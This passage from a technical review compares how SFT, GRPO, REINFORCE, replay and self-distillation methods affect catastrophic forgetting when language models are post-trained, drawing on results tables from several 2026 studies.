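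Training on stored answers may also make the KL penalty more important. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares GRPO with DPO (direct preference optimisation, a relative of SimPO) on stored pairs of answers. With the KL coefficient at 0, GRPO still produced correctly formatted output every time, while DPO broke the format at low coefficients. But the GRPO reward directly penalised badly formatted output, so the result is weak evidence about behaviour that the reward ignores.

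### What changes along with the author

Comparing REINFORCE with SFT comes closest to changing only who wrote the training samples, but REINFORCE also samples new answers as the model changes, while SFT reuses the same stored answers. SFT also had only one GPT-4o answer per question, whereas GRPO sampled 64 and REINFORCE presumably did too.

Sampling also changes how much each question counts in training. If the model gets a question right half the time, REINFORCE trains it on about 32 answers to that question. If the model never gets it right, it learns nothing from that question under REINFORCE, while SFT still trains it to imitate a solution. SFT also teaches the model GPT-4o's way of laying out an explanation along with the chemistry.

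Shenfeld and colleagues also searched a wider range of settings for SFT than for RL. They tried learning rates up to 0.00009 for SFT and 0.00005 for RL, and their search allowed 80 combinations of settings for SFT and 10 for RL. Since they compared the best trade-offs each method could reach, the wider search should have helped SFT, which makes its worse result more convincing. But the comparison doesn't show whether RL forgets less because the model writes its own answers or because those answers are recent.

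### How fresh the answers must be

Chen and colleagues tested this with Self-SFT, whose answers all come from the starting model. If it were enough for the model to be the author, Self-SFT should forget about as little as GRPO. For the two smaller models, the drops on prior tasks, in percentage points, were:

| Model and target task | GRPO | Self-SFT | SFT on 70B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 1.6 | 6.9 | 26.2 |
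| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 0.3 | 34.6 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | −0.6 | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 0.6 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 0.5 | 14.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 0.9 | 19.5 | 29.5 |

Self-SFT forgets far more than GRPO in all six rows, and in three of them it forgets more than SFT on a much larger model's answers. The clearest case is Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, where the drop is 34.6 points with Self-SFT and 28.9 with SFT. Self-SFT does better than SFT on IFEval, where SFT may be teaching the small models the larger model's writing style.

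This is hard to explain only by which answers a model trains on. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that removing the wrong answers from the starting model's output leaves the fully correct distribution closest to that model, so Self-SFT's target requires about as little change as possible. The damage probably comes from how Self-SFT trains on that target. It trains twice on each of a few sampled answers per prompt, and can keep fitting their accidental wording long after the model has learned everything useful from them. It may also make more updates. If half the starting model's five answers to each of the 12,000 MMLU prompts are correct, an epoch has 30,000 examples.

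The learning rate also matters here. When Chen and colleagues ran Self-SFT at 0.00001, a tenth of their usual rate for the small models, it forgot less but did not reach the same target accuracy, even after ten epochs.

Chen and colleagues also ran Iterative-SFT, which uses new answers at every epoch, on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B. The target tasks were IFEval and MMLU, and they trained until target accuracy matched that of SFT. Iterative-SFT reached comparable or higher accuracy with little or no more forgetting than GRPO. At a batch size of 128, an epoch over these datasets is probably on the order of a hundred updates, so a model can apparently train on answers that many updates old without forgetting much.

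This is the best evidence that freshness matters in its own right, because Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT both train on the model's own samples, with the same filter and the same loss. Fewer epochs cannot explain the difference, since Iterative-SFT trained for as many rounds as necessary while Self-SFT stopped after two. But the test did not include Countdown or Llama 3.2 1B, the model with the largest drop under Self-SFT.

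Another variant, between GRPO and Iterative-SFT, is SFT on the answers that GRPO generated during its run. GRPO trained on each answer soon after generating it, but the SFT model learns from answers it did not generate. Chen and colleagues report that this model gained marginally less than GRPO and forgot only slightly more.

Shenfeld and colleagues found something similar in a toy experiment. They trained a small network to classify images of clothes and, when shown a digit, to name a digit of the same parity. Any even digit is correct for an image of a 4, so many different ways of answering score perfectly. They then fine-tuned the network on the digit task alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. SFT on the outputs of a fully trained RL model matched RL on both tasks, to within noise.

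In the toy experiment, the student never wrote its own training data, yet it forgot no more than the RL model. So strict on-policy sampling is not necessary if the supplied answers are suitable. It may be enough that they come from a model that stayed close to the student's starting point. In a related result, *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) reports that rewriting a fixed training set to fit a 7-billion-parameter language model's own distribution reduced forgetting on general reasoning benchmarks compared with SFT on the original text.

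### Exceptions in both directions

SFT on answers the model didn't write does not always cause forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and measured forgetting on TruthfulQA and part of MMLU. A mild SFT run raised GSM8K accuracy from 44.8% to 51.2% and left the average of the other two tests essentially unchanged. RL raised GSM8K accuracy to 47.2% and lowered that average by 0.2 points. A deliberately harsh SFT run, with five epochs and a learning rate of 0.0005, lowered GSM8K accuracy to 42.0% and the average by 6.4 points.

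With gentle training, SFT taught this small model more than RL did and caused no more forgetting. Comparing RL only with the harsh SFT run would have suggested that training on outside answers causes more forgetting. Nie's results cover one small model and one target task, but Piskorz and colleagues also find no consistent on-policy advantage in forgetting when they vary who writes the text in distillation.

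Nie also used the damaged model as a teacher. The student began each answer and the teacher continued it, so each answer had two authors. The student scored 46.6% on GSM8K, dropped 1.6 points elsewhere, and beat its teacher on all three tests. This suggests that a poor teacher can still give useful guidance at the points the student reaches.

Training a model on its own fresh answers does not guarantee that it keeps its abilities. *CFA* (2026) reports severe forgetting after ordinary GRPO training of Qwen3-VL models, on a measure that considers only the benchmarks that suffered most. The worst case was training on medical textbook questions, where that measure fell by 67.4% of its original value. The models still wrote fluent, well-structured reasoning, but it no longer matched what was in the image.

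*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) gives a more favourable example from robot control, where models trained with RL on one task after another forgot little. On-policy RL was necessary in that setting but not sufficient, because replacing it with SFT brought the forgetting back, and so did removing any one of the other factors the analysis identified.

### The same RL answers in a different order

Most of these comparisons change both the text of the answers and their timing. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) changed only the order. They collected every answer with a positive advantage from a GRPO run, then trained two copies of the starting model on those answers with SFT, each for a single pass. They gave one copy the answers in the order GRPO had produced them and the other copy the same answers shuffled.

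Shen and colleagues study a different kind of forgetting from the one Chen and colleagues measured. During RL on a fixed set of prompts, a model can lose the ability to solve some of those prompts, or similar ones, while its average score rises. Shen and colleagues call this endogenous forgetting because changes in the model shift its training data. As the model improves, its answers change, and so do the prompts that GRPO can learn from, which are those with a mixture of right and wrong answers.

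Average accuracy hides these losses, so they split it into two parts. Let $m(q,t)$ be the probability that the model solves test prompt $q$ at checkpoint $t$, and let $m^*(q,t)$ be the highest value it has reached so far. Averaging over prompts, they define

$$\text{attained gain} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[m^*(q,t) - m(q,0)\right]$$

$$\text{unrecovered loss} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[m^*(q,t) - m(q,t)\right].$$

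The net improvement is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time at the start of training, 80% halfway through and 50% at the end, its attained gain is 60 points, its unrecovered loss is 30 and its net improvement is 30.

The experiment tested models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters on competition mathematics, programming, and logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. The table also gives pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct, which indicates how many problems the model can still solve at all. Each cell lists the result for temporal order, then the result for shuffled order.

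| Task and model | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0 / 48.6 | 9.5 / 7.2 | 79.6 / 79.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 / 14.0 | 7.9 / 3.6 | 51.9 / 59.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 16.5 / 14.3 | 7.3 / 4.4 | 46.8 / 52.1 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 28.4 / 25.4 | 4.7 / 2.9 | 84.7 / 85.1 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 41.8 / 37.5 | 12.4 / 4.3 | 71.2 / 77.6 |
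| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.8 / 33.4 | 7.3 / 2.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 |

Temporal order led to more unrecovered loss in all six settings. It also led to more attained gain, so the models had more to lose. In four settings, the extra loss outweighed the extra gain, so final accuracy was lower. The exceptions were the logic puzzles and Qwen2.5-3B on programming.

One possible explanation is that GRPO stops learning from prompts the model always solves, so those prompts disappear from the later part of the stream. Shen and colleagues tested this by keeping the correct answers to those prompts, and the pattern remained. They also tracked one model's loss on answers it had already trained on. With the answers in temporal order, the loss levelled off and then rose slowly, while it stayed lower with the answers shuffled.

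Shuffling the GRPO run's answers reduced forgetting, which suggests that fresher samples are not always better. A model that starts from the same parameters as the GRPO run and trains on its answers in order should stay roughly close to the model that generated them. Shuffling breaks that match by putting answers from the end of the run into the first batches, which should have made forgetting worse if closeness to the current model were all that mattered. Shuffling probably helped because every stage of training then included a mixture of early and late answers.

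This does not directly contradict Chen and colleagues, because their prior tasks were unrelated to the training task, whereas Shen and colleagues tested new problems from the training domain. Fresh samples could protect a model's safety behaviour during mathematics training and still let it lose some of its mathematical ability.

### Replaying earlier successes

Answers can't be shuffled during real RL because the later ones don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues instead used replay, which stores successful answers and mixes them into later updates. Adding replay to SFT in temporal order reduced unrecovered loss by 0.8 to 6.9 points and raised pass@64 in all six settings, but improved final accuracy in only three.

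They then added replay to GRPO itself. Each update combined the usual GRPO objective on fresh answers with a small SFT term, weighted at 0.1, on stored answers. They replayed prompts with low recent success rates more often, with a cooldown to keep the same prompts from recurring too soon. Replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings. For Qwen3-8B, the largest model tested, it cut unrecovered loss on mathematics from 17.5 points to 4.5 and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. Standard GRPO had reduced that model's pass@64 from 77.3% to 68.8%, but with replay it finished at 75.5%.

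The eighth setting was a puzzle in which letters stand for digits. Standard GRPO had almost no unrecovered loss there, but mainly because it stopped learning within about 150 steps. The model no longer produced correct answers to problems it had once solved, so GRPO had nothing left to reinforce. Replay supplied those answers again, and final accuracy rose from 31.8% to 58.6%.

The replayed answers are off-policy because an older version of the model wrote them, and the extra term treats them exactly as SFT would. Yet adding them to on-policy training made the model forget less. Old answers do not necessarily cause forgetting, at least when they are the model's own successes and it also trains on fresh ones.

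Shen and colleagues also compared replay with a KL penalty towards the starting model, using coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01. On mathematics, both penalties limited the gain and still left more unrecovered loss than replay did. On programming, the starting models could already solve most problems within 64 attempts. The stronger penalty preserved that ability but sharply limited new learning.

Replay can directly protect skills that the model acquired later, unlike a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It also made training more stable. On mathematics, standard GRPO collapsed at learning rates of 0.000003 and 0.000006, and the KL penalty did not reliably prevent this, while the runs with replay kept improving. Storing past rewards for each prompt, without the answers, helped on programming but left much more unrecovered loss than replay.

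### Stale samples in RL

Shenfeld and colleagues say they did not study online off-policy algorithms, which keep generating new samples but learn partly from older ones. This is an important gap because RL on language models is often slightly off-policy. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) measure staleness as the number of updates made on each batch of sampled answers. Strictly on-policy training makes one update per batch, but they note that four is typical. They also note that small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them add to the mismatch.

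Raising the number of updates between rounds of sampling to 1,024 meant that a run of 4,096 updates sampled new answers only four times. With GRPO's usual clipping, the model learned less, because clipping removed much of the signal from old answers. The model learned well at first with looser clipping, but then collapsed.

They traced the collapse to wrong answers. GRPO kept lowering the probability of the same stored mistakes until the current model would almost never write them. It still updated the later tokens of those answers, which followed openings the model now rarely wrote. Skipping any wrong answer that contained a very improbable token kept training stable. The resulting method matched or beat standard GRPO's average on mathematics benchmarks for four of five models and trained about 1.5 times as fast on average.

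*GAC* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO tolerates less staleness. Accuracy fell at a staleness of 16, and training collapsed at 32. Correcting the gradients brought Qwen3-8B back up to 53.7% at a staleness of 16, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training. So the amount of staleness that training can tolerate depends heavily on the algorithm.

*DORA* (2026) describes an asynchronous system, in which sampling and training run at the same time. Answers from the current model were correct 58.9% of the time and answers one version old 55.6%, but the gap vanished among problems of similar difficulty. Harder problems take longer to answer, so the model is more likely to have changed by the time the answer is finished. A study of forgetting in such a system would need to control for problem difficulty when comparing newer answers with older ones.

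These three works measure success or stability on the trained task, so they show that a model can learn the task from stale samples, but not what happens to its other abilities. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varies the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates answers, from offline to fully online training. Testing prior tasks at each setting would show how forgetting depends on staleness.

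Some off-policy RL experiments report forgetting, but they don't show whether old samples caused it. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes an off-policy method that relies on a language model's ability to follow instructions it isn't trained on. In every run, the model eventually lost this ability and the training score collapsed to zero. The paper has no matching on-policy run for comparison.

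In a simulated parking task, off-policy RL forgot less than on-policy RL. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training control agents on four parking manoeuvres in sequence, with 500,000 steps on each. PPO, an on-policy algorithm that learns from recent samples, lost earlier manoeuvres after moving to new ones. SAC, an off-policy algorithm that stores past experience in a replay buffer, retained them as long as the buffer held enough old samples. These agents are not pretrained language models, and SAC's advantage came from continuing to train on the old tasks. Still, the result shows that on-policy sampling alone does not reliably prevent forgetting.

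### Text that the model generates from memory

SAC needs stored experience of its earlier tasks, and the developers of a language model often have no access to its original training data. But a language model can generate text resembling that data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used such text to protect models during SFT. They froze a copy of the starting model, sampled text from it without giving it a task, and trained with the combined loss

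$$L = L_{\text{new task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}.$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on outside data. The second penalises changes in the model's behaviour on the replay text, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In the preferred version, the second term is the KL divergence from the frozen model to the current one at each token. Unlike GRPO's penalty, this one applies to old material, which is where Luo and colleagues' bound on forgetting implies a penalty should apply.

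In a toy experiment, a model with two million parameters learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000, one after the other. It completely lost each earlier skill without replay, but kept them all when it replayed examples it had generated. A model with 205 million parameters, fine-tuned on mathematical text with a strong KL term, forgot little whether the replay text was real pretraining data or text the model had generated.

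In the most realistic test, Marek and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They gave the instruction-tuned model only the token that marks the beginning of a text, instead of the usual user request, and it produced passages resembling pretraining data, such as stories, scientific abstracts and code. They measured forgetting as the fall in average accuracy on MMLU and two other tests of knowledge and reasoning.

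Ordinary SFT improved the model's Verilog but lowered its scores on those tests. Adding the KL term almost eliminated the drop, whether the replay text came from the model itself or from the training data of OLMo 3, an unrelated open model. When ordinary next-token training on the OLMo text replaced the KL term, the model forgot more than it did with no replay at all.

Whether it matters who wrote the replay text depends on the loss. Next-token training teaches the model to imitate the text, so text from another author pulls it towards a new distribution. The KL term only trains it to keep making the same predictions as before, and almost any text similar to its original data works. On the model's own text, the two losses have the same average gradient, but next-token training is noisier because it learns from one sampled token at each position, while the KL term uses the probabilities of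 all possible tokens.

All the Verilog answers were off-policy, so training on self-written answers to the new task is not the only way to prevent forgetting. Developers already combine outside data with text written by the model. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture of outside task data, text generated by the unmodified model and some of the model's original post-training data.

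Replay worked less well when a model had little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with six million parameters on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. Even with the KL term, its Spanish could improve only if its English got worse. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. Apart from the Verilog test, their experiments used very small models, so it is unclear how close today's heavily trained large models are to this limit.

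## Does the reward signal protect prior behaviour?

GRPO also differs from SFT in how it weights its training samples. Lai and colleagues argue that GRPO protects old abilities because it weights each answer by its advantage. They also considered the KL penalty and written-out reasoning as explanations, and found little sign that reasoning was responsible. A GRPO model that answered directly during training averaged 59.4% across their seven visual datasets after training, almost the same as GRPO with reasoning.

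### The reward-variance argument

Their argument starts from a measure of how much a single update $g$ threatens old tasks, which they call its forgetting risk:

$$\mathcal{R}(g) = g^\top F\, g$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information on the old tasks. For steps of the same length, the risk is higher in directions that affect old answers more strongly.

Take one prompt, and let $s(y)$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and $I(y) = s(y)^\top F\, s(y)$ the risk of training on answer $y$ with a weight of one. SFT on a supplied answer $y^*$ has risk $I(y^*)$. RL multiplies the gradient by the advantage $A$, so its risk is $A^2 I(y)$, and its average over the model's own answers is

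$$\mathbb{E}[A^2 I] = \mathbb{E}[A^2]\,\mathbb{E}[I] + \mathrm{Cov}(A^2, I).$$

If the baseline is the average reward, then $\mathbb{E}[A^2]$ is the variance of the reward. Lai and colleagues then make two assumptions. The covariance is small, and the model's own answers are on average about as risky to train on as the supplied one, so $\mathbb{E}[I] \approx I(y^*)$. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{RL}})] \approx \mathrm{Var}[r]\cdot \mathcal{R}(g_{\text{SFT}}).$$

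For rewards between 0 and 1, the variance is at most 0.25. With 0/1 rewards, it reaches that maximum when the model solves the prompt half the time, and falls to 0.09 at 90% accuracy and about 0.01 at 99%. RL should therefore change the model less as the model gets better at its task.

The algebra is correct, but it supports the conclusion only weakly. Because risk grows with the square of the update, cutting the risk to a quarter is the same as halving the SFT gradient. The theorem therefore describes RL as SFT with smaller steps, and smaller steps also teach the model less. In their experiments, Lai and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for SFT and 0.000001 for RL. For the same gradient, a step one-tenth the size has one-hundredth the risk, a much larger reduction than the factor of four that the theorem guarantees. SFT also used batches of 24 examples and RL batches of 512, so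 SFT probably took many more steps over the same data.

The second assumption, that supplied answers and the model's own answers carry equal risk of forgetting, is a bigger problem. An answer that the model would rarely write tends to produce a large gradient, which is one of the main reasons to suspect that supplied answers cause forgetting. The assumption rules out this explanation from the start.

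The theorem also does not match GRPO, which divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. This makes the mean squared advantage exactly 1 in any group with both right and wrong answers, whatever the variance of the reward. Lai and colleagues also trained with two algorithms that skip this division. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, and ReMax subtracts the reward of the answer the model produces when it always picks the most likely token.

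| Method | Final average over seven datasets (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.0 | 10.4 |
| ReMax | 53.9 | 3.8 |
| RLOO | 59.6 | 2.1 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | 2.3 |

If scaling by the reward variance were the main protection, RLOO should forget clearly less than GRPO, but it doesn't. The test is imperfect because common optimisers such as AdamW rescale gradients, which cancels much of any uniform difference in size. But this rescaling would also weaken the theorem's prediction.

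The RL methods forgot less than SFT, but they also learned less on some tasks. On PathVQA, a dataset of questions about pathology images, the starting model scored 21.8%, the final GRPO model 41.3% and the final SFT model 62.2%. PathVQA was the second-last dataset in the sequence, so the SFT model had little further training that could make it forget. In a later version of the paper, Lai and colleagues note that they report single runs and that there is still no rigorous theory of how the reward, the data source and interference between tasks interact.

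### REINFORCE without an advantage estimate

Chen and colleagues dispute this account by training with REINFORCE, which weights each answer by its raw reward of 0 or 1. The mean squared weight on a prompt then equals the model's accuracy on that prompt, so it rises as the model improves, while the reward variance falls. At 90% accuracy, the mean squared weight is 0.9 and the reward variance is 0.09. REINFORCE therefore lacks the protection that Lai and colleagues describe.

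The results, in percentage points, were:

| Model and target task | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
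| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On MMLU and Countdown, REINFORCE forgot no more than GRPO. But it also learned less in every row, so we would expect it to forget less. With Llama on Countdown, REINFORCE gained 7.5 points and GRPO gained 60.4, so that result is almost no evidence of how much REINFORCE would forget if it reached GRPO's accuracy.

Comparing REINFORCE with SFT avoids most of this problem. On Countdown, Qwen gained 11.9 points with REINFORCE and 10.4 with SFT, but its scores on other tasks held steady with REINFORCE and fell by 29.2 points with SFT. On MMLU, Llama gained 8.6 points with REINFORCE and 11.1 with SFT, and its scores on other tasks fell by 38.5 points with SFT. So smaller gains on the target task can't explain why REINFORCE forgets so much less than SFT, and most of the protection against forgetting doesn't require the advantage estimate. *RL's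 Razor* reached the same conclusion at matched accuracy on chemistry questions.

The advantage may add some protection of its own on IFEval. Llama gained almost the same amount with GRPO and REINFORCE but forgot more than twice as much with REINFORCE. Qwen gained far less with REINFORCE and still forgot more, so the difference in forgetting would, if anything, be larger at equal gains. Chen and colleagues treat these as similarly low levels of forgetting, which seems too generous for a drop of 7.7 points. However, the KL penalty could contribute to the difference, because GRPO used one and Llama on IFEval is also the case where removing it made a difference. If the REINFORCE runs had no penalty, the comparison changes both the advantage and the penalty.

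### When every answer in a group gets the same reward

GRPO could also limit forgetting because it often makes no update. Suppose the model answers a prompt five times and all five answers are correct. Each reward is 1, so the mean is 1, and subtracting it from each reward leaves zero. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is also zero, but implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so each advantage is zero. GRPO multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all five answers are wrong, because the rewards and their mean are all 0.

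This happens more often as the model improves. If it solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that five independent answers are all right or all wrong is

$$p^5 + (1-p)^5.$$

If each sampled answer to a prompt is correct with probability $p$, the chance that five independent answers are all right or all wrong is 6% when $p$ is 0.5, 59% when $p$ is 0.9 and 95% when $p$ is 0.99. When each answer's reward is measured against the group average, a group with identical rewards produces no reward gradient. Late in training, most prompts may therefore contribute only through the KL penalty, which still pulls the model back towards its reference if beta is above zero.

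REINFORCE, by contrast, raises the probability of each of the five correct answers, although the model has nothing left to learn about correctness. Averaged over every answer the model could give, these updates cancel, because probabilities must sum to one and so can't all rise together. The updates from five samples don't cancel exactly, so the model drifts towards whichever wording it happened to produce. SFT likewise keeps pushing the model towards the wording of the supplied answers after the model can solve the problem.

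A reward that also scores format can produce an update even when every answer in a group is wrong. Lai and colleagues gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. Suppose all the answers in one of their groups of eight are wrong, and only one has the wrong format. Seven answers then get 0.1 and one gets 0. After GRPO divides by the small standard deviation, the badly formatted answer has an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others has +0.38. The model therefore receives a full-sized update that trains only its formatting.

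GRPO might therefore forget less because it changes the model less. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* fits this idea. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-VL models learned to solve jigsaw puzzles, a task chosen because it was absent from existing pretraining data. SFT taught the task quickly but caused severe forgetting, while RL taught it more slowly and preserved earlier knowledge. Because slow learning and low forgetting appeared together, the result can't show that one caused the other.

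A filtering experiment by Lai and colleagues comes closer to a test. Before training on each dataset, they sampled a few answers to every prompt and discarded the prompts on which the model never earned a reward. This kept 37% to 81% of the prompts, depending on the dataset, and cut total running time from 154 hours to 87. Many of the discarded prompts would have given GRPO no signal, at least at first, so each batch should have contained more prompts that could change the model after filtering. Forgetting rose from 2.3 points to 4.5, as expected if prompts without a signal had been diluting the updates, but it was still less than half of SFT's 10.4.

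That increase may have other explanations. Some of the discarded prompts would have become solvable during training, and discarding them also removed the KL penalty on them. In a smaller control on two datasets, a model trained on a random subset of the same size forgot 0.8 points and the filtered model forgot 0.3, the opposite of what dilution predicts. All of these differences are small and come from single runs.

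The other evidence counts against light updates as the main explanation. REINFORCE keeps updating on solved prompts, yet it forgot almost nothing on MMLU and Countdown. In Shen and colleagues' replay experiments, adding updates on old successes reduced forgetting. With GRPO, Llama gained 60 points on Countdown, more than twice SFT's gain, without losing anything elsewhere. Such a large change in behaviour is hard to call a light update. An experiment that equalised the total parameter movement of SFT and GRPO would test this explanation better than any of these comparisons.

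### Learning from demonstrations without a reward

If the reward were essential, removing it from on-policy training should bring forgetting back. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, removed it with a method they call self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). It needs only the kind of data that SFT uses, a prompt $x$ with an expert demonstration $c$, and one model plays both teacher and student. The student sees the prompt and writes an answer. The teacher sees the prompt and the demonstration, with an instruction to respond in its own way, and assigns probabilities to each token the student could have written at each point. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

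$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\right]$$

In practice they found that the forward KL at each token worked best, with the student still writing the text. The teacher's parameters were a moving average of the student's.

This can also be written as RL with a hidden reward. When a KL penalty ties each update to the current model $\pi_k$, the best next model is proportional to $\pi_k(y \mid x)\exp(r/\beta)$. Rearranging gives the reward as a difference of log-probabilities between the best next model and the current one. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model behaves like that best next model once it has seen the demonstration, so the reward becomes

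$$r(y,x,c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x).$$

An answer earns a high reward if the demonstration makes the model more likely to write it. Nothing checks whether the answer is correct, so any protection of prior behaviour must come from something other than a correctness signal.

They tested the assumption on ToolAlpaca, where a model must turn a user's request into the right call to a software tool. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems unaided and, as expected, all of them when given the matching demonstration, which contains the answer. With the demonstration in its prompt, the model serves as the teacher. The teacher stayed closer to the starting model than a model trained on the same demonstrations with SFT did, with a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

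The main experiments trained Qwen 2.5 7B on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning, and measured forgetting on six general benchmarks. On each task, SDFT reached higher accuracy than SFT and was the only method to avoid a significant loss of earlier abilities. When one model learned all three tasks in turn, SDFT kept the earlier skills, while SFT lost each one as soon as training moved to the next.

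A test on Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers, shows one way SFT can harm a model. The medical training data contained answers without reasoning. SFT on this data shortened the model's responses from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, the model wrote 4,180 tokens and its accuracy rose to 43.7%. The SDFT teacher was the same model, and it still reasoned at length after seeing a short demonstration.

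These results show that low forgetting doesn't require an explicit reward, but they are less clear about what keeps forgetting low without one. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students on stored text from the same teacher, and these students did better than ordinary SFT but worse than SDFT. That comparison measured accuracy on tool use, so it shows that fresh samples help learning, but not whether they reduce forgetting. The researchers also chose each baseline's settings by its accuracy on the new task, which could favour an SFT learning rate that causes more forgetting than necessary.

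SDFT depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry questions, a 3B model scored lower with SDFT than with SFT, while a 7B model scored four points higher and a 14B model seven points higher. SDFT also took about four times as long as SFT. Students picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", which make sense only for a teacher that is given a text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly removed these phrases, but the problem suggests how much a student can copy when every token is a target.

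### Turning feedback into token targets

Neither SDFT nor its SFT baseline uses a reward, so those results can't show how a dense target compares with a reward. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), works on tasks where a program can test the answer. The model attempts a problem several times, and the teacher is the same model with feedback $f$ added to its prompt. The feedback can be an error message or a correct answer from the same group of attempts. The teacher generates no new text and only recalculates the probability of each token in the original attempt, given the feedback.

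The advantages show the difference from GRPO. In the version Hübotter and colleagues used, without division by the standard deviation,

$$A^{\text{GRPO}}_{i} = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G), \qquad A^{\text{SDPO}}_{i,t}(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, while SDPO gives a separate advantage to each possible next token at each position. In one example, the model wrote a function listing the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was that $n$ should be left out. The teacher's next-token probabilities differed from the student's at the few tokens that set the end of the range, and mostly matched elsewhere. SDPO can also learn from a group of five wrong answers, which gives GRPO no signal, if the feedback contains some information about what went wrong.

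Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems and tested the final models on instruction following, open-ended requests, creative writing and general knowledge. As another baseline, they ran SFT on correct answers that the initial teacher had written with access to feedback.

| Method | Programming (%) | Average of held-out tests (%) | Creative writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
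| Starting model | 27.9 | 43.5 | 13.7 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 42.7 | 41.4 | 8.9 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 | 10.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 | 11.1 |

SDPO learned the most and forgot the least, although the held-out averages of the three trained models differ by only a point. The result is more useful as evidence against two simple theories of what protects the model. If rewarding the whole answer protected it, SDPO should have forgotten more than GRPO. SDPO should also have forgotten more if lighter updates protected the model, since it gets a signal from nearly every answer. The SFT baseline also lost only 2.1 points, far less than SFT usually loses in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. Its training text came from the starting model with some extra information, so it was probably already close to what that model would write.

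In a separate ablation, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages into a single number for each answer, as in GRPO. Programming accuracy fell but stayed above GRPO's. So SDPO learns faster partly because the feedback contains more information and partly because its signal is denser. They did not measure forgetting in this ablation, so it is unknown whether density affects it.

### Where dense targets forget more

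In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO in a harder setting, with mathematics, science, tool use and programming in sequence. They used several versions of the teacher, including one frozen at the starting model and one that moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step.

They first trained on each domain separately and tested on ten benchmarks. Averaging their scores over the eight benchmarks outside each training domain gives these changes from the starting model, in percentage points:

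| Training domain | GRPO | SDPO, frozen teacher | SDPO, 5% teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.7 | −0.9 | −2.0 |
| Science | +0.8 | +5.8 | +5.6 |
| Tool use | +0.4 | +5.1 | +2.6 |
| Programming | +0.3 | +3.1 | +1.5 |

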